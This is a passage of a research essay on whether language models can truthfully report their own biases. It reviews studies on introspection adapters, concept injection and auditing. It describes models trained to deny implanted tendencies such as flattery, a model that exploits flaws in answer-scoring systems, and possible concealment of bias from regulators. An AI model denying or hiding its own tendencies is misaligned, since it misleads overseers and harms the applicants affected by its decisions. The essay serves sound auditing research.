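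The lower half of the table seems more relevant to demographic bias, because nobody had implanted those preferences. But most people could guess something about what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal, and another model might make the same guess. The comparison with the original models rules out guessing only for the implanted preferences. To test whether the other reports draw on self-knowledge, researchers would need to compare them with another model's guesses. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison for demographic gaps, and the models' forecasts about themselves were no better than forecasts about AI agents in general.

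The models were also reporting the preferences of characters, such as Macbeth's dislike of large condos, rather than admitting a bias of their own. No developer has trained a model to deny such preferences. But a model asked how heavily it weights gender may have a ready answer of zero, regardless of what it has learned about its own decisions.

### Training a model to deny what it does

Models trained to hide their tendencies show how easily such an answer can cover up self-knowledge. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 tendencies, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Some versions learned their tendency from example conversations and others from invented documents. They then trained all the versions not to confess their tendency.

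Before the models were trained to deny their tendencies, those that had learned them from conversations admitted them in response to about 9% of prompts, and those that had learned them from documents did so for about 51%. After the more effective of two methods of denial training, the rates were about 1% and 2%, respectively. All 56 models still showed their tendencies.

The training changed what the models reported, but it evidently didn't remove the behaviour, so a model's denial after such training is poor evidence about what information it has. Ordinary alignment training is less targeted, since developers mostly teach models to avoid discriminatory statements rather than to deny a particular hiring bias. It may have a similar effect on answers to questions about race and gender, but this experiment can't show that it does.

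These models named their tendency only 9% of the time, even though they had learned it from examples, as Betley and colleagues' models had, and nobody had yet trained them not to disclose it.

### An add-on that makes models describe themselves

If models have information about their tendencies but don't report it, further training might bring it out. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that gets many different models to describe how fine-tuning has changed them. An adapter is a relatively small set of extra numbers that modifies a model's calculations and can be attached or removed.

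The researchers first made 682 altered versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. One version always chose the cheapest home, another mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, and another downplayed fire risks. Most of the altered models had learned from examples alone. The researchers then attached the same introspection adapter to one altered version after another and adjusted only the adapter, so that each combination produced the right description:

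original model + change 1 + adapter → description of change 1

original model + change 2 + adapter → description of change 2

The right description depends on the change, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising one and has to learn to draw on whatever the change has left inside the model. The researchers then trained it further to prefer accurate descriptions over plausible inventions. After that, they could attach it to a newly altered model and ask, for example, whether the model had any unusual characteristics.

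They tested the main version of the adapter on the AuditBench models, which had learned to deny their tendencies in ways that weren't covered in the adapter's training. An AI agent used the adapter to question each model and made ten guesses about its hidden tendency. At least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internal workings. These figures measure the agent's guesses, not the accuracy of the self-reports. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their tendency correctly at least occasionally.

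Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out an ability the models already have. In a smaller model, just adding a fixed shift to the internal activity at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They also examined the intermediate calculations of a model that had learned to add a safety warning to every sentence. Even without the adapter, words related to warnings and protective gear appeared there when the model had to describe itself, but they faded before they could affect its answer.

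For an employer, the most important test is whether an introspection adapter can reveal behaviour that was already in the starting model. An adapter ordinarily learns to describe differences from that model, and a released model's gender bias is part of it. To imitate this situation, Shenoy and colleagues took two models that already had a hidden behaviour and trained new adapters to report other changes, but not that behaviour. When questioned, the models with these adapters described the hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of their answers. The rates were 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter, and 0% without an adapter.

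In one of those two behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. This has the same form as a demographic bias, because the model treats people differently according to who they are. However, none of Shenoy and Sheshadri's examples involves race, gender or age. The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers is also much more obvious than a gap of a few percentage points, and most people would have no expectation about whether a model should deny it.

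Correct descriptions in 8% to 10% of answers are of limited use because introspection adapters often invent behaviours in the others. They do so especially when attached to the original model, and the invented behaviours resemble those they learned to describe in training. Adding models with benign behaviours to the training examples lowered the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it made the adapter less likely to report bad behaviour. An adapter trained on many biased models could similarly learn to report bias in every model. Before trusting its reports, researchers would need to know how often it reports the same bias in a model that treats paired prompts alike.

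Direct questions may work better than open ones. After Shenoy and colleagues included yes-or-no questions in the training, an adapter was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a particular behaviour. "Do you favour women when you screen applications?" is also a yes-or-no question, but the study tested behaviours that researchers had deliberately implanted.

An adapter that helps a model report its habits may still not help it report their common cause. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers. It reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and two without it, but even with the adapter it never reported that it was trying to get high scores. A hiring model might report that it favors applicants with certain hobbies without connecting those hobbies to gender.

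### Changes that nobody planned

The distinction between implanted and native tendencies is not sharp, because fine-tuning can affect both. In Wang and colleagues' hiring study, alignment training strengthened the models' demographic preferences. It also shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and those of gender and race towards higher odds. Much of a current model's demographic bias may therefore come from fine-tuning, like the tendencies in these experiments, but as a side effect that nobody wrote into the training examples.

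Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models can report changes of this sort. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, which other people had made for their own purposes. With 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories, they measured how readily each version complied with harmful requests, scored from 1 to 5 by an AI judge. The quantity to report was:

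shift = average score of the fine-tuned version − average score of the original model

A positive shift means that the version had become riskier. The researchers trained introspection adapters to report whether a version had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, then tested them on versions they had held back. They also designed a new adapter that processes the original model's calculations and the effect of the fine-tuning separately, instead of only their sum. The table shows how often each method was right:

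| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always the commonest label in training | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Classifier reading internal states | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
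| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing in all four columns, so an employer would have learned nothing useful by asking a fine-tuned model whether it had become riskier.

The adapters helped a great deal, but at best they were modestly more accurate than a fixed answer (always giving the most common label), and the ordinary adapter was less accurate than it in three of the four columns. Accuracy makes a fixed answer look better than it is, as it does with flat denials of bias. For Qwen in familiar categories, the fixed answer scored only 26 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, while the two adapters scored 61 and 58. The adapters' reports therefore did contain information about individual models.

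That information needn't come from a model's ability to describe itself. The classifier in the table is a separate, simple program that uses the model's internal states to predict the shift, and it scored 61 on the same measure. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results alone don't show that adapters are more useful in practice than such a classifier. An adapter can also write a description of the change, and both kinds of adapter did much better at that task than the fine-tuned models did without an adapter.

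The categories the adapters trained on include one for hate, discrimination and harassment, in which a model scores badly if it complies with harmful requests, such as a request for abusive text about a minority. This doesn't measure demographic bias in decisions, since a model could refuse every such request and still favour men when it screens job applications.

Researchers could apply the same method to demographic bias by replacing the harmfulness score with a gap measured by paired prompts. They would measure the gender gap in hiring decisions for each of several hundred fine-tuned models, train an adapter to report how the gap had changed, and test it on models left out of its training. The measurements would have to be precise, because noise would otherwise hide many of the changes.

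The training set would also need a mix of models that favour men, models that favour women and models that favour neither. If nearly all of them favoured women, as the aligned models in Wang and colleagues' study did, the adapter could learn to answer "I slightly favour women" every time. With a mix, it could be right about all of them only by basing each report on the model being described.

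## Why the reports go wrong

Suppose a bank has a model approve or reject loan applications. The model rejects Jalen Washington but approves the same application under the name Connor Walsh. The bank runs each version 50 times and almost always gets the same decision for each, so the difference isn't noise. The model also rejects Darius Brooks, whose debts are so large that it would reject him under any name. When the bank asks whether the name affected each decision, the model answers "no" both times, which is wrong for Washington but right for Brooks.

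At least five things could produce the wrong answer. The model may repeat something about fairness that it learned in training. It may take the question to be about how it ought to decide. It may guess from the contents of the application, as any reader could. It may hold an internal trace of the name's effect that doesn't reach its answer. Or it may have the right answer available and withhold it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the bank words its question about Washington in three ways:

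| Explanation | "Does an applicant's name matter?" | "Did the name change this decision?" | "Fair or not, what will you decide if we rerun this as Connor Walsh?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained answer | No | No, as for Brooks | Reject, as for Brooks |
| "Did" taken as "should" | No | No | Approve |
| Guess from the application | No | Whatever another model would guess | Whatever another model would guess |
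| Trace doesn't reach the answer | No | No, but "yes" is internally more likely than for Brooks | Reject, but "approve" is internally more likely than for Brooks |
| Withholding | No | No, unless the model has less reason to hide it | Reject, unless the model has less reason to hide it |

All five explanations predict the same answer to the first wording, so the bank can't use it to choose between them. The other two wordings help most if the bank also asks about Brooks, asks another model the same question or changes the consequences of a denial. The explanations can also combine. For instance, training might keep an internal trace out of the answer.

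### Repeating a trained answer

A model trained to deny bias should be equally likely to deny it whether or not the applicant's name affected its decision. If the bank asked about many applications like Washington's and many like Brooks's, the model's balanced accuracy would be 50%, and its probability of answering "yes" would be about the same for both groups.

Developers train models in ways that could produce a rehearsed answer about bias. According to *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, developers align models not to use race or gender in their judgements, and models increasingly refuse or hedge when a prompt mentions these attributes. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, small models learned to reject stereotypes but kept reproducing them. However, a single rehearsed answer can't explain the varied forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected.

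The bank could also ask about the influence of something developers have no reason to train models to deny, such as an applicant's hobby. If the model reported the influence of hobbies accurately but denied the influence of names, fairness training would be the likely cause. If it denied both, the problem would be more general. The omissions in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* included a physician's position in the list as well as gender, which hints at a general problem.

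### Answering what it should do

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a relevant example, although it isn't about bias. If someone asks how you would answer the question "Was Lincoln the 14th president?", you can answer this question about yourself just by working out whether he was, without examining your beliefs.

A model asked "Did the name change your decision?" might instead answer the question "Should a name change a loan decision?", to which the right answer is "no". GPT-3.5 may have done this in its interview with Mao and Zhao.

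If the model mistakes a question about what it did for one about what it should do, an unambiguous question should solve the problem. The bank could ask first whether a name should matter and then whether it did. This probably wouldn't prevent a denial the model learned in training. More precise wording did little for accuracy in the experiments described earlier, but those involved tasks such as predicting house prices, where a model is unlikely to make this mistake.

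The third wording in the table allows a similar shortcut. A model can correctly predict its decision on Connor Walsh just by deciding on his application, without detecting that his name affected the decision.

### Guessing from what anyone can see

One possible explanation is that a model infers its answer from the application and from common knowledge. If so, another model with the same information should be just as accurate. This explanation has the most direct evidence on demographic bias. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' forecasts of their own demographic gaps were no better than their forecasts for AI agents in general.

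Other kinds of self-report show the same pattern. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their own temperature (the randomness setting). A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. But it also cites a positive result from Binder and colleagues, and calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states (knowledge that an outside observer would lack).

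*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The second is that the report must come from a representation of another internal state, rather than directly from that state. The paper then re-examines two kinds of test that had seemed to show introspection.

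In one kind of test, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's internal activity as it reads them. They show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Models do this well, but they may not need knowledge of their own activity to do it. Many of the sentences described something a person had done, and the groups tended to match whether it was wrong, which any reader can judge. When Singh and colleagues formed new groups that still reflected internal activity but had no connection to right and wrong, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. In another version of the test, a simple classifier given only the initial encoding of the words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well as the models.

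The other kind of test is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers record a model's internal activity when a prompt asks about bread, for example, and subtract its average activity for other words. They add the difference to the model's activity in a conversation that doesn't mention bread, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. This meets the condition of privileged access because the model can't infer the answer from the text.

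Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when "manipulation through the prompt" was offered as an answer. The researchers conclude that the models may detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has changed their internal state. They consider the current evidence insufficient to show that models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't.

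A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity crossed a threshold could be very accurate and still fail their second condition. An equally simple detector for the influence of names would still be useful to a bank if it kept working on new applications. So the condition matters more for whether a report counts as introspection than for whether the bank can believe it.

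Plunkett and colleagues' experiment held up better. In it, models reported the weights they had learned for fictional characters. Singh and colleagues accept that the models couldn't have guessed these weights from the prompt. But fine-tuning may have stored each character's preferences as a fact, which the models then looked up without observing any decision.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* offers a similar explanation for this experiment and for models that describe themselves as risk-takers. A model can write both Spider-Man's choices and his account of his values from one idea of the character, without examining itself. It may write an AI assistant's decisions and self-descriptions in the same way. This could explain a false denial of bias. If the model's idea of the assistant includes being fair, but its preference for Connor Walsh comes from somewhere else, it will reject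 Washington and still describe itself as fair.

The essay also warns that a model might be able to report one kind of internal state but not others, because each could need its own mechanism. If so, evidence that models can detect injected concepts would reveal little about whether they can report how a name affected their answers.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model might deny the name's effect in both cases even though its internal activity distinguishes Washington's application from Brooks's. If so, researchers should be able to get the right answer by changing how the model processes the question, without giving it new information about the case.

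In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used concept injection to study introspection in language models, mostly Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts, one at a time, partway through the layers the model uses to process text, and asked it whether it detected a thought. With the standard prompt, it detected a moderate share of the injections and never reported one that wasn't there.

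To find out how the model detects injected concepts, Macar and colleagues used a separately trained approximation of the model that splits its calculations into many small features. They ranked these features by how strongly each pushed the answer towards "no". The top 200, which they call gates, tend to be most active without an injected concept. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

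Yet when the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes" and had it name the concept, it was still right 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset. The model still held much of the information, even though it now usually answered that nothing had happened. The researchers traced the calculation backwards and found very many earlier features that respond to an injection and turn the gates down. The model therefore answers "no" by default, and "yes" only when there is enough evidence of an injection.

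Training appears to have created this default. Before alignment training, Gemma reported a thought in about 40% of cases, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

But alignment training also seems to limit the ability. Weakening Gemma's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, a single fixed adjustment to the model's activity, trained on some concepts and tested on others, raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

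A denial of bias could work in the same way, with the model answering "no" by default because the trace of a name's effect is too weak to change that answer. Concept injection can't establish this, because it is a large artificial disturbance, while the effect of a name is an ordinary part of the model's calculations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly addresses this concern by showing that the components that detect artificial anomalies also help the model report signals that arise naturally. But the models it tested had special training, and it leaves open whether ordinary models have privileged access.

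*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Even when the models denied detecting anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. The later layers suppressed this signal.

When the models did report an injection, they often guessed its content. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Correct guesses tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something has happened without identifying what it was, and then make up an answer, much as people did in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. A model might similarly detect that something unusual had influenced its decision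 on Washington, but wrongly give his debts as the reason.

Some of Lederman and Mahowald's control questions gave results that complicate the case for introspection. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At one setting where it did distinguish the two, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often. They still conclude that models seem able to introspect, at least about injections.

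In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend the claim that models can have introspective access against the objection that they only detect anomalies. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on that change through an internal route and doesn't just translate it directly into words. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and had three smaller models name the place. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. One group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped select the place. When the researchers reset the first group, the model often answered "none" even though the second group still carried the location.

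Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to bias, the weights behind a model's choices. They taught Qwen3-32B the preferences of fictional characters through examples of choices, as Plunkett and colleagues had done, and tested it repeatedly during training:

| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reported weights and choices |
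|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Step 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

Nobody trained the model to report its weights. At step 1,000, its preferences already drove its choices, but its reports mostly didn't reflect them. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer and found that the learned preferences were five or six layers earlier in the later version than at step 1,000. They suspect the model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough for later layers to use.

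Researchers retrained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14B model that had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. Its reports became much more accurate. A model can therefore have information that reliably drives its decisions but is in the wrong place to inform its reports.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell a grounded report from a lucky guess. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. The two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't yet establish whether an individual model's reports are grounded.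 An accurate reporter with a low score might be reaching the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices.

Researchers could apply this test to a model with an implanted bias against certain names. The evidence on demographic attributes is more limited. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that a user's stated race or gender shifted models' internal estimates of the user's expertise, but hardly changed the reading level of their answers. Models can hold demographic associations that a particular output doesn't reveal. But an estimate of expertise describes the user, not how the user's race or gender affected a decision. A model that denied adjusting its reading level to the user's gender would also have been mostly right.

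### Information the model withholds

To show that a model is concealing its bias, researchers would need evidence that it could have given the right answer and that its denial depends on the consequences of admitting the bias. For example, the model might acknowledge in its written reasoning that Washington's name counted against him, but deny this in its reply to the bank. Or it might admit the effect to someone who appeared to be an engineer fixing the system, but deny it to someone who appeared to be a regulator.

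Models can conceal biases, or what they know about a user, when researchers tell them to. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method for finding unmentioned biases by instructing models to apply a bias and keep it out of their reasoning. The method identified 34 of the 40 hidden biases. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, researchers instructed models to use their knowledge of a user's gender but deny having it. The second experiment concerned a fact about the user rather than a bias, and neither shows that a model would hide its own bias without such instructions.

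Gemma's reports improved after researchers weakened its tendency to refuse, but two explanations fit this result equally well. Gemma may have stopped withholding what it knew about its biases, or it may just have become less likely to answer "no" by default.

Tests that don't ask for a self-report can at least show whether a model can use information about itself. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Many of the models did this to some extent, even after Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's length and topic. But the effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3, and it varied between sets of questions.

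The bank could set up a similar game in which the model chooses a few of its own rejections to rerun under another name and earns a point for each decision that flips. If the model consistently picked applications like Washington's over ones like Brooks's, and did so more reliably than another model with the same record of past decisions, it would have usable information about the effect of names. If it still denied that names mattered, a lack of information couldn't explain the denial. The bank would then have to vary the consequences of admitting the effect to find out whether the model was withholding that information or repeating a trained answer.
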